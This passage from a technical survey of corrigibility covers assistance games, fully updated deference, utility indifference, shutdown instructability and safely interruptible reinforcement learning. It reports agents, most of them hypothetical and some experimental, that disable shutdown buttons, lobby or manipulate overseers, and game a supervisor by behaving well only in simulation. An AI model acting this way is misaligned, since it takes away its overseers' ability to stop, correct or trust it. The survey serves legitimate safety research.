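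When the code is legacy, the user's answers are wrong on both versions. She refuses the code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Her answers are sensible given what she knows, but to the assistant she looks like a supervisor who is always wrong. The overseer model must therefore represent what she can see as well as the fact that she is rational.

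If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. More generally, the paper proves that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, or if its observations add nothing to the human's. The assistant never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own.

Between these extremes, a better-informed human doesn't always get more deference. In a variant with three equally likely versions of the operating system, one type of code has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and another has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. A user who sees only the first digit of the version number can't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, and the pair does best if the assistant always asks, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, she can block the second type on version 1.0 and allow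 it on version 1.1. The pair then does best if the assistant asks only about that type and runs the other without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3 but means the assistant bypasses her half the time.

The paper also describes games in which an assistant defers less because it knows less, or because it can send the human more messages. Dable-Heath and colleagues studied two robots that are unsure whether their interests conflict, and found that in some conditions a robot becomes *more* inclined to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. A designer therefore can't assume that changing what one side knows will change deference in the expected direction, though how often such cases arise in practice remains an open question.

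In the file-deletion examples, bypassing the user raises the payoff that she herself is trying to maximise. According to the paper, this may still make things worse, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about.

### After the robot has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises the problem of fully updated deference, a more general version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worry about other sources of information. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, a press of the switch gives it no further information.

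Suppose the warehouse robot could learn for certain what the supervisor wants by reading a collection schedule on the office computer. Jamming the button, reading the schedule and acting on it would be worth 6, minus some amount for the trouble. Waiting for a perfectly rational supervisor is also worth 6, but waiting for one who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. With the supervisor who errs, the robot therefore prefers to jam the button if that amount is less than 0.5. Yudkowsky adds that a robot can foresee that it will eventually have all the available evidence, so it already has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

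If the schedule is accurate, the supervisor loses little, because the robot does what she wants. The objection is more serious if further learning leads the robot to the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that believes people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI infers that people want one of the other two. Letting her press the switch looks better than guessing between them, since people left to themselves might pursue the right one. But the AI could do better by staying on, finding out which one people prefer and then making as many as possible. Its model doesn't include the possibility that people would be horrified by a universe full of paperclips, so pressing the switch can't communicate that.

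### Wide priors and better-informed humans

Stuart Russell replied to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell says the paperclip example requires a prior that assigns zero probability to everything people really want. He says a robot with a weak, wide prior would act cautiously, ask permission and gradually converge on the truth. Yudkowsky answers that the robot would stop looking for evidence once it expected to lose more by looking than it would gain, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects its average estimate at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule people can currently state.

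A wide prior would rule out the paperclip case as described, but the robot also needs to know how evidence about people relates to what they want. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether clearing the pallets is worth 10 or −10 to the supervisor. It then finds three records indicating that she wants the space, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If it treats the records as independent, it becomes 98.5% sure. But a clerk copied all three from one schedule, so the robot should be only 80% sure. If the supervisor errs 10% of the time, a robot that knew about the clerk would wait for her decision, because waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 6. The mistaken robot goes ahead, even though its prior gave the correct value a 50% chance.

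The robot could also be uncertain about clerks and every other way people's words and actions might fail to reflect what they want. Carey finds this reply impractical because reasoning properly over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, any of which may contain an error.

Russell also argues that small errors are tolerable. If the robot's final estimate of human utility is only 0.1% off, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than on their own. This is convincing if designers can measure the error by its results. They can't infer the error from the size of the mistake in the code, since the fault in Carey's robot is a single wrong sign.

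In another reply, Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as an action the robot could propose like any other. The robot would ask first unless it already knew what the human would decide, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the robot continuing to do it. But a human who sometimes errs might refuse the request, which gives the robot a reason not to ask. The human may also be trying to stop what the robot will do *after* observing.

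A further defence is to keep the human better informed than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows her utility function exactly may lack a fact she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. For example, the supervisor may have just smelled gas near the pallets. This gives the robot a reason to wait that remains even after it has learned what she wants. However, the file-deletion examples show that having some private knowledge is not enough for her to be sure the robot will defer. Knowing everything the robot knows would be enough, but that is hard to arrange when people use the robot because it notices things they miss.

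Yudkowsky concedes that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so teaching a robot to learn them is some progress. But he denies that it is progress on shutdown, because a robot with a perfect rule would be safe to leave running, and one with a flawed rule would not let people switch it off to fix the flaw. This seems right about a robot that has finished learning, but it is less clear for one that still has much to learn and no easier way to learn it than from its overseer.

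### The cost of a partial model

The two press probabilities needed in the pallet example depend on what the supervisor can see, whether her answers are sincere and where her mistakes come from. A robot that has to work out these probabilities for itself in new situations needs a model that covers all of this. A designer who relaxed a ban on human models just enough to allow such a model would allow something close to the detailed psychological kind that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid because it makes manipulation easier.

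It is also unclear whether designers could install a suitable model in a modern AI system. Astral Codex Ten argues that training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network towards behaviour that earns reward, gives designers no natural place to specify uncertainty about what humans want. Russell replies that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

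A partial model of the overseer can be worse than none, provided that the robot with no model has some other reason to stop. If it has no such reason, it may jam the button, as the crate-maximising robot did. In Carey's game, the human gets at most −1.05 when stopping depends on the robot's reasoning about her, and 0.9 when the robot is hard-coded to obey and can't avoid the order. The hard-coded robot became dangerous again only when it could both anticipate a shutdown order and find a way around it. A robot that never anticipated such orders would have no reason to take the detour unless the detour had some other benefit.

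## Utility indifference and compensated shutdown

Carey's hard-coded robot was safe until it could anticipate a shutdown order and find a way to avoid it. Utility indifference is meant to remove the robot's motive for doing so by adding a compensating term to its utility, so that it expects the same utility whether or not somebody shuts it down.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the method with a story. The builders of an AI don't fully understand its motives, so they rig it with explosives and have someone ready to detonate them. An ordinary AI that planned to turn on the builders would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding would skip that step, because the extra step would only give its plan another chance to fail. The builders could then still destroy the AI, and they would need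 access to its utility function but wouldn't need to understand it.

### Deriving the correction

Soares and colleagues develop the idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, sees whether the button is down, and then takes another. Its normal utility, *N*, covers its job, and its shutdown utility, *S*, rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the outcome is worth *N*. If somebody does, it is worth *S* plus a correction *f*, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

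*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

The first term adds the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, so it has no motive to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no motive to cause one. The correction is the same for every second action, so it can't influence what the agent does after a press. The agent then shuts down, as *S* favours.

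Let *p* be the probability of a press after action *a*. The expected utility of *a* is

(1 − *p*) × E[*N* | no press, *a*] + *p* × (E[*S* | press, *a*] + *f*(*a*)).

Substituting for *f* cancels the terms in *S* and leaves

(1 − *p*) × E[*N* | no press, *a*] + *p* × E[*N* | no press, *a*] = E[*N* | no press, *a*].

The probability of a press cancels out of the agent's expected utility, so the agent ranks its first actions by what they would achieve if nobody pressed the button. It won't sacrifice any utility to make a press more or less likely, and it doesn't need to know who might press the button or why.

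Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the warehouse robot, shutting down is worth 0, and the probability of a button press is 0.3. The robot can prevent a press by disabling the button.

| Robot's choice | Probability of a press | Value without the correction | Value with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.3 | 7 | 10 |
| Disable it at a cost of 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Disable it for free | 0 | 10 | 10 |

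Without the correction, the robot disables the button, because disabling it is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. With the correction, a press is worth 0 + 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 and the robot doesn't disable it. If disabling the button didn't reduce the robot's utility, both choices would be worth 10.

Raising the probability of a press to 0.9 would lower the uncorrected value of leaving the button alone to 1, but the corrected value would stay at 10. The correction also works in the other direction. If shutting down were worth 50, an uncorrected robot would expect 22 from leaving the button alone at the original probability, and would look for ways to get it pressed. A correction of −40 would bring the value back to 10.

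*AI indifference through utility manipulation* explains why the method changes the AI's utility instead of making the AI believe that the event can't happen. A false belief would produce the same behaviour, but a capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. It would still prefer to avoid the event, so it might change the belief back.

### Conditioning on the press

Although *p* cancels out, the agent still has to calculate E[*N* | no press, *a*]. It can do this by conditioning, which means averaging over only the futures in which nobody presses the button. If those futures are unusually good, the agent will overvalue the action.

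In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, which is worth 5, or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm, the coin lands heads in every future without a press, so the agent values building it at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise decision theories that favour actions for the good news they bring. An agent that couldn't reach its button might resolve to provoke someone into pressing it whenever it had bad luck.

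An attentive supervisor can have the same effect as the arm. Suppose a careful route delivers 10 crates, while a fast route delivers 12 half the time and tips the load the other half, delivering none. The supervisor presses the button if and only if the load tips. The fast route delivers 6 crates on average, but a robot with the correction values it at 12, because the load stays upright in every future without a press, so the robot takes the fast route. If she pressed at random, it would value the fast route at 6 and take the careful one. The robot doesn't need to know how often she presses, but its choice depends on when she presses, which is grade-three information about her.

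Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same fault in a simpler scheme. The agent gives a fixed weight of 75% to futures where its shutdown button isn't pressed and 25% to futures where it is, whatever the real odds. It could then buy a lottery ticket, resolve to press the button itself if the ticket lost, and behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Armstrong's original proposal recommended a different kind of event, something like a quantum measurement, to trigger the explosives. This would keep the event's probability constant and prevent the AI from becoming certain of the result beforehand, since such certainty could make the correction divide zero by zero. An event unrelated to anything before it would also give the AI no information about what had happened earlier. A supervisor's decision does depend on earlier events, because her role is to react to what the robot does.

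### Setting the button by intervention

The agent can avoid managing the news by using a causal intervention to calculate the correction. In its world model, it sets the button to "not pressed", written do(no press), and leaves everything that happened beforehand unchanged. This doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The fast route is worth 6 again. Soares and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning as a possible fix but leave the details to future work.

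Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate a related remedy with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the audience is underage, and a human checks 1% of people at random and corrects any mistakes. Judging people honestly earns the robot about 0.5 per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband. Their remedy bases the reward for drinks on the age of people the human has checked, which the robot cannot influence. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

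Even with intervention, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, as it did with conditioning, because it ranks actions by E[*N* | do(no press), *a*]. Suppose a press at noon is 99% likely. One job moves 10 crates, all at the end of the day, while another moves 4 by noon and 5 in the afternoon. The robot chooses the first job because 10 is more than 9, although that job will move only 0.1 crates on average, compared with 4.05 for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and note that a designer may sometimes want it.

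*Indifference utility functions* instead gives each press a small chance of failing to change the AI's utility, and bases the compensation on what the AI would expect after a failed press. This also prevents the AI from managing the news. If the arm presses the button after tails and the press fails, the coin is still tails, so building the arm is worth only 5. But this definition makes the AI plan as if every press will fail.

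A further variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for both possibilities. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, attribute it to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

E[*N* | do(no press)] + E[*S* | do(press)].

The agent can't gain by changing the odds that the shutdown button is pressed, because the real odds don't appear in its formula, but it does take into account what would happen after a press. The disadvantage is that it prepares equally for a press whether one is nearly certain or very unlikely. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events, and so could treat the actual world as almost impossible.

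### Why the agent neglects its off switch

An agent with the original correction has no reason to keep its off switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine one that is writing software to control heavy machinery. Suppose that adding code to halt the machines when somebody presses the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that *S* assigns −1,000 to a press that leaves them running. If the agent leaves out the halting code, it gets 10 from *N* when nobody presses the button. The correction is then 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so it also gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 when somebody does. If it includes the code, it gets 9.99 either way, so it leaves the code out. A larger penalty would make no difference because the correction would grow to match it.

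Because the compensation makes up for the shutdown, the agent won't use any resources to repair a broken button or avoid provoking a press. If driving too close to people saves the robot a few seconds but makes the supervisor more likely to stop it, the robot will still do it.

Soares and colleagues think this problem will be harder to fix than managing the news. They asked for an agent that behaves exactly like an *N*-maximiser until somebody presses the button, and an *N*-maximiser would not give up any *N* to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They add that Armstrong's (2015) version of indifference, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids this problem but still makes agents take bad gambles, as if they had false beliefs.

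The compensation may not last, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the reward that the agent will pursue after the change, which should make the compensation more stable. Armstrong had also warned that a self-improving AI might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defecting in situations the correction doesn't cover.

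### Small costs and small rewards

Carey tests compensation in the game with the faulty robot, where shutting down is worth 0 to the human. If the designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it, so the game is worth 0 to the human.

A more careful designer might set the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would expect from continuing once it has reached the point where the human can stop it. If avoiding that point would slightly reduce the robot's expected reward, the robot doesn't avoid it. The human can then stop a faulty robot, and the game is worth 0.9, as it was with the hard-coded robot. But avoiding that point might instead slightly increase the robot's expected reward, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else. A faulty robot would then avoid that point, and the human would have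 no strategy with a positive expected value.

Carey also considers keeping the robot exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, but its choice would then often be undefined. The designers could have it defer to the human in a tie, but it would face a tie whenever it could shut down, and a robot that always deferred would have little autonomy. This objection seems weaker against the formula of Soares and colleagues, because their agent is indifferent only before the button is pressed and prefers to shut down afterwards. The problem of small rewards does apply to their agent, though, since it will disable the button if doing so raises *N* at all.

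### Holtman's reply

Soares and colleagues conclude that how to design a corrigible agent remains wide open. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to meet all five of their requirements for a utility function with a shutdown button, including the requirement that an agent build only subagents that obey the button. He attributes part of their negative result to how they model the agent. Their model keeps the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world and proves that, in a large class of non-hostile worlds, his agent has an incentive to preserve it. The agent also has an incentive to preserve the part of the function that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed, as long as a press has some chance of happening.

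He illustrates the design with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1. People will press the button after six time steps unless the agent lobbies them to do it earlier or later. Each time it lobbies, it builds nine cars in that step instead of ten. Without the correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. With the correction, it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of power shown, which ranged from 0.2 to 5 time steps gained per lobbying action. It built petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards.

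Holtman's correction is the value of continuing under the old rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones. The agent calculates it when somebody presses the button, so the designers don't need to find the right balance in advance. The simulated agent's world model treats people as physical processes like the weather. The agent can predict the future perfectly, including when people will press the button, so its restraint can't be due to ignorance of what they will do.

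Under this design, a bribe can still persuade the agent to remove its own correction. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars to do this. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it takes more than 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. But too large a penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of its resources to protecting against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. It would also make it easier to extort the agent by threatening to change its reward function.

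The agent must also lose something by pressing or disabling the button. It left the button alone when interfering reduced production by 1%, but always interfered when doing so raised production by 1%. Carey found the same sensitivity to small rewards. Holtman thinks designers can usually address this by building the hardware so that interfering with the button takes substantial resources.

In a follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) extends the method to a terminal through which people can revise an agent's goals as well as switch it off. He claims that the method partially, and sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people.

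### When indifference keeps people in control

Carey and Everitt group Holtman's design with other forms of utility indifference, and conclude that no algorithm proposed by 2023 satisfied all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. They also give a formal account of what an indifference method would have to achieve. They call it shutdown instructability, and it has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any subagents. A chatbot that opened a new window after its user asked it to stop would not be obedient.
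- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever the information she has implies that she would do better if the agent stopped. The agent must ensure that she remains vigilant.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. This prevents the agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero for the human. They also define a weak version, in which the agent only has to obey requests that occur when it follows its policy. An agent that would ignore a request it never receives could still meet the weak definition.

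They prove that utility indifference secures the weak version if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever the agent's first action is the best one for its normal task, assuming no shutdown request, the human remains vigilant.
2. Any such first action leaves the agent able to obey.
3. Both a request to shut down and its absence always have some chance of occurring.
4. Shutting down never leaves the human worse off than the baseline, whatever the agent has done.

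Causal indifference secures the full version under weaker conditions. The policy it selects must still be cautious and keep the human vigilant, but only *some* obedient policy has to exist. If the agent can build a subagent that obeys shutdown requests or one that doesn't, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down will make it build the obedient one. Utility indifference can't rely on such a penalty because its correction cancels the penalty.

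Both methods can fail if the human doesn't remain vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a human is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or to continue. If the AI doesn't manipulate her, she requests shutdown exactly when she wants it. The AI earns a small reward for manipulating her, after which she may not request shutdown even when she wants it. Under either form of indifference, the AI manipulates her and then obeys whatever she says. Her expected utility is −1/4, so she would have been better off shutting it down immediately.

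The AI manipulates her for the small reward, not to avoid shutdown, and nothing in its objective penalises the loss of her vigilance. Unlike the crate-maximising robot, an indifferent warehouse robot would not take a longer route behind the tall racking to hide from the supervisor. But if the hidden route were slightly shorter, the robot would use it every day, and she would have little chance to see what might make her press the button.

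### Whose model contains the overseer

To tell whether the vigilance condition holds, somebody must know what the supervisor can see, what she wants and how she responds. Under either form of indifference, the robot doesn't need to know this. Its objective contains the normal utility and the shutdown utility, but nothing about vigilance. The condition is part of the proof, and the designer is responsible for making it true. A designer who noticed the hidden aisle could put a camera there or close it to robots, without telling the robot anything about what the supervisor notices.

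Carey and Everitt's own algorithm puts this knowledge into the agent. The agent maximises its normal utility subject to explicit constraints that it be obedient and cautious and that the human be vigilant, so it must estimate how likely the human is to be vigilant under each policy it considers. Because their definition of vigilance depends on the human's true utility function, this estimate requires an overseer model at grade four. They acknowledge that designers who had that utility function could tell the agent to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful. They suggest approximations instead, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or penalising large and irreversible effects.

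How much an indifferent robot itself has to know depends on how it calculates the value of an action. If it uses conditioning, it needs to know which events tend to accompany a press. The fast route shows that such a robot can exploit a careful supervisor without representing her mind. Forecasts of this kind were hard to classify under a ban on human models. If the robot uses intervention, it needs to know what a press does and which events the press doesn't affect, such as a load that has already tipped over. It doesn't need to predict when the supervisor will press, so grade two is enough unless people affect its work in some other way.

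## Safe interruptibility and learning that ignores interruptions

Designers can also change how an agent learns without changing its goal. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider agents that people interrupt repeatedly during training. They call an agent safely interruptible if these interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek more interruptions.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Anything that happens regularly during training, including interruptions by its supervisor, can affect what the agent learns.

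### A robot in the rain

In their example, a robot can stay in the warehouse and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns 1 per box, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. If each trip or sorted box counts as one round, a trip earns 1 without interruptions but averages 0.5 with them, which is less than sorting earns. A robot that learns from its total reward will therefore stay inside, although its reward function correctly describes what the designers want.

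The difficulty arises when the robot keeps learning while people interrupt it. If people needed the button only after training, the designers could train the robot without interruptions and add the button afterwards.

Orseau and Armstrong first redefine an interruption so that the button makes the robot follow a fixed interruption policy, such as going back inside, rather than having a person carry it indoors. The learning algorithm then records going back inside as the robot's own action rather than as an event in its environment. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the algorithm uses the record.

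### One interrupted step

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry towards a target based on the reward *r* and the next state *s*′. Q-learning uses the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

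where the maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa uses the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy that the agent is following, interruptions included.

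Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The robot has already learned that once it is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. Its entry for going outside is therefore 0.9, compared with 0.6 for sorting. It goes out, somebody presses the button, and it goes back in.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Target | New entry for going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Carrying a box, the best action | 0.9 | 0.90 |
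| Sarsa | Going back, the action taken | 0 | 0.81 |
| Safe Sarsa | Carrying a box, chosen by the robot's own policy | 0.9 | 0.90 |

After four interrupted trips in a row, Sarsa's entry would be 0.59 and the robot would start to prefer sorting. If people interrupted half of all trips, the entry would settle around 0.45. Q-learning's entry doesn't change, because the value of being outside still depends on the best action the robot could take there.

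Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the policy the robot would have followed without the interruption, and uses that action in the update even if the robot did something else. The table shows the case where that action is carrying, as it will be except when the policy selects an action at random.

The effect resembles the compensation in utility indifference. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the method as roughly updating after an interruption as if the agent had received the reward it expected. Here the expected value comes from the table, so the designers don't have to calculate a correction.

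Discarding the interrupted rounds can introduce another bias. If the delivery robot discarded the trips on which the supervisor stopped it for tipping its load, it would overvalue the fast route, just as it did when it conditioned on no press. With Q-learning, the robot keeps the record that the load tipped, so it values the route correctly.

### The formal guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption scheme with three parts. The function *I* takes the agent's history *h* and determines whether to start an interruption, for example because a signal has arrived or the robot is close to a cliff edge. The interruption policy π_INT determines what the agent does then. The third part, θ_t, limits the probability of an interruption at time *t*. An agent with its own policy π chooses action *a* with probability

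θ_t *I*(*h*) π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ_t *I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*).

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and every π_INT, there is some sequence θ_t approaching 1 such that

*V*\*(*h*) − *V*^π(*h*) → 0

over time, along the history that the interrupted agent produces. *V*^π is the expected discounted reward from following π from then on without interruptions, and *V*\* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. So the agent's own policy must approach the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time approach zero.

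They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong version under these conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa can fail even the weak one:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, so the updates shrink, but not too quickly.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy increasingly chooses the action with the highest entry.

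The last condition explains why θ_t can't be 1. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time it went outside, and it always obeyed, it would never carry a box or learn what carrying one is worth. The limit θ_t is the probability that the robot obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it.

One schedule that works depends on *n*, the number of visits to a state. The robot's own policy picks a random action with probability *c*/√*n*, and the robot ignores a press with probability *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. With *m* actions available, the chance of trying any particular one is at least *cc*′/(*mn*). Because the sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, the robot tries each action infinitely often.

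If *c*′ is 1, the robot ignores one press in ten on its 100th visit to a state and one in a hundred on its 10,000th. A smaller *c*′ would make it more obedient but slow its exploration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to stop an agent "at any point", using mechanisms that operate outside its reasoning and that it can't tamper with. A robot that must sometimes ignore its button to learn properly doesn't meet that standard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation, which could let the learner explore while the real robot stays still.

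### Tests on small grids

Leike and colleagues also built a test of interruptibility. An agent in a grid must pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at each step. An interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in the corridor until the episode ends, but the agent can prevent this by detouring to step on a button. The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not.

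Rainbow passed only after a small code change made it learn from the action the agent took instead of the one it had proposed. In the warehouse example, if the log recorded the proposed action, "carry a box", whenever the button sent the robot back inside, half of its attempts to carry a box would appear to earn nothing. Q-learning would then value going outside at 0.45, just as Sarsa does.

The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning only partly explains these results. Langlois and Everitt (*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, 2021) extend the theory to any outside change to an agent's actions and show that the deciding factor is what the algorithm optimises. They tested four algorithms on a version of the off-switch task and on a second task, where drinking whisky gives the agent a small reward but then makes it move mostly at random.

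| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same update as Safe Sarsa) | The next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | The next action taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each policy tried | Yes | No |

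Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone, although some of its runs fluctuated between strategies late in training. The last column shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions, since an algorithm that disregards changes to its actions also disregards damage it does to itself. Designers can avoid this by recording the whisky's effects as part of the world and the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions, but they must decide in advance how to classify each effect.

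In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent could exploit a flaw in its reward function. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in simulation, and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning produced a policy that exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor caught it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. This policy only specified how to choose actions in three states and did not represent the supervisor. But the search had tried many policies and kept those that earned more reward, so the supervisor's reactions still shaped the result. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this kind of outside selection, and here it was enough to produce deceptive behaviour without an overseer model.

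These results matter for current systems because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. Leike and colleagues say that such methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every such algorithm could be made safely interruptible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested a different remedy, changing the agent's goal, on neural networks trained with an actor-critic method, the family that includes A2C. The agents had to reach a square on a grid and decide whether to accept shutdown. Those with the transformed goal learned to accept it, while agents from the other training configurations accepted it less than 10% of the time. When nobody could send a shutdown signal, the transformed agents performed about as well as the others. This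 is encouraging, but a small grid is very different from the settings in which language models work.

### Several learners at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by following too closely, despite a small penalty, and Adam can no longer brake when there is snow on the road. Bob's car can learn to do this without modeling Adam's fear, because it only has to learn that following closely gets it to its destination sooner.

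The original definition compares an agent's policy with the best possible one, but when several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that agents keep exploring and that interruptions not affect individual updates. The second requirement means that, given the current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table must not depend on θ.

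Q-learners meet this requirement if each can see all the others' actions, but they can fail if each sees only its own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, and interruptions force the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The more often people interrupt the second agent, the less often the first earns a point by choosing 0, and the first can't detect the cause.

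The remedy is to tell every agent whether anyone was interrupted during a step, and to discard the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding them causes no bias under their conditions, although it was a mistake in the example of the tipped load. In their model, interruptions depend on the state and the chosen actions, not on what happens afterwards. The example breaks this condition if a whole trip counts as one step, because the supervisor presses the button only after seeing the result. Their proofs are also limited to agents that store what they learn in tables, and they warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

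### Interruptions after training

Interruptions can disrupt an agent after training even if they don't bias what it learns. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that uses a memory of earlier observations to avoid other aircraft. When a pilot or safety system temporarily took over, the memory kept updating on the results of manoeuvres that the drone's policy hadn't chosen. This raised the risk of collision once the policy regained control. They tested three memory designs that took account of the interruption, and the best reduced these collisions by 74% compared with the standard design. So an agent with no reason to resist an interruption may still need to know that one has happened in order to resume safely.

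Some developers do the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong recommend and train robots to *avoid* interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander whose supervisor triggers an emergency stop if it descends too fast near the ground. An existing method that optimises only for avoiding stops taught the lander to stay away from the ground altogether. Their own method keeps the lander's policy close to an earlier one that has some useful information about the task, and the lander lands successfully. Training on the stops uses information that a safely interruptible learner would ignore, but it also gives the robot a reason to prevent them.

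### Foreseeing the switch

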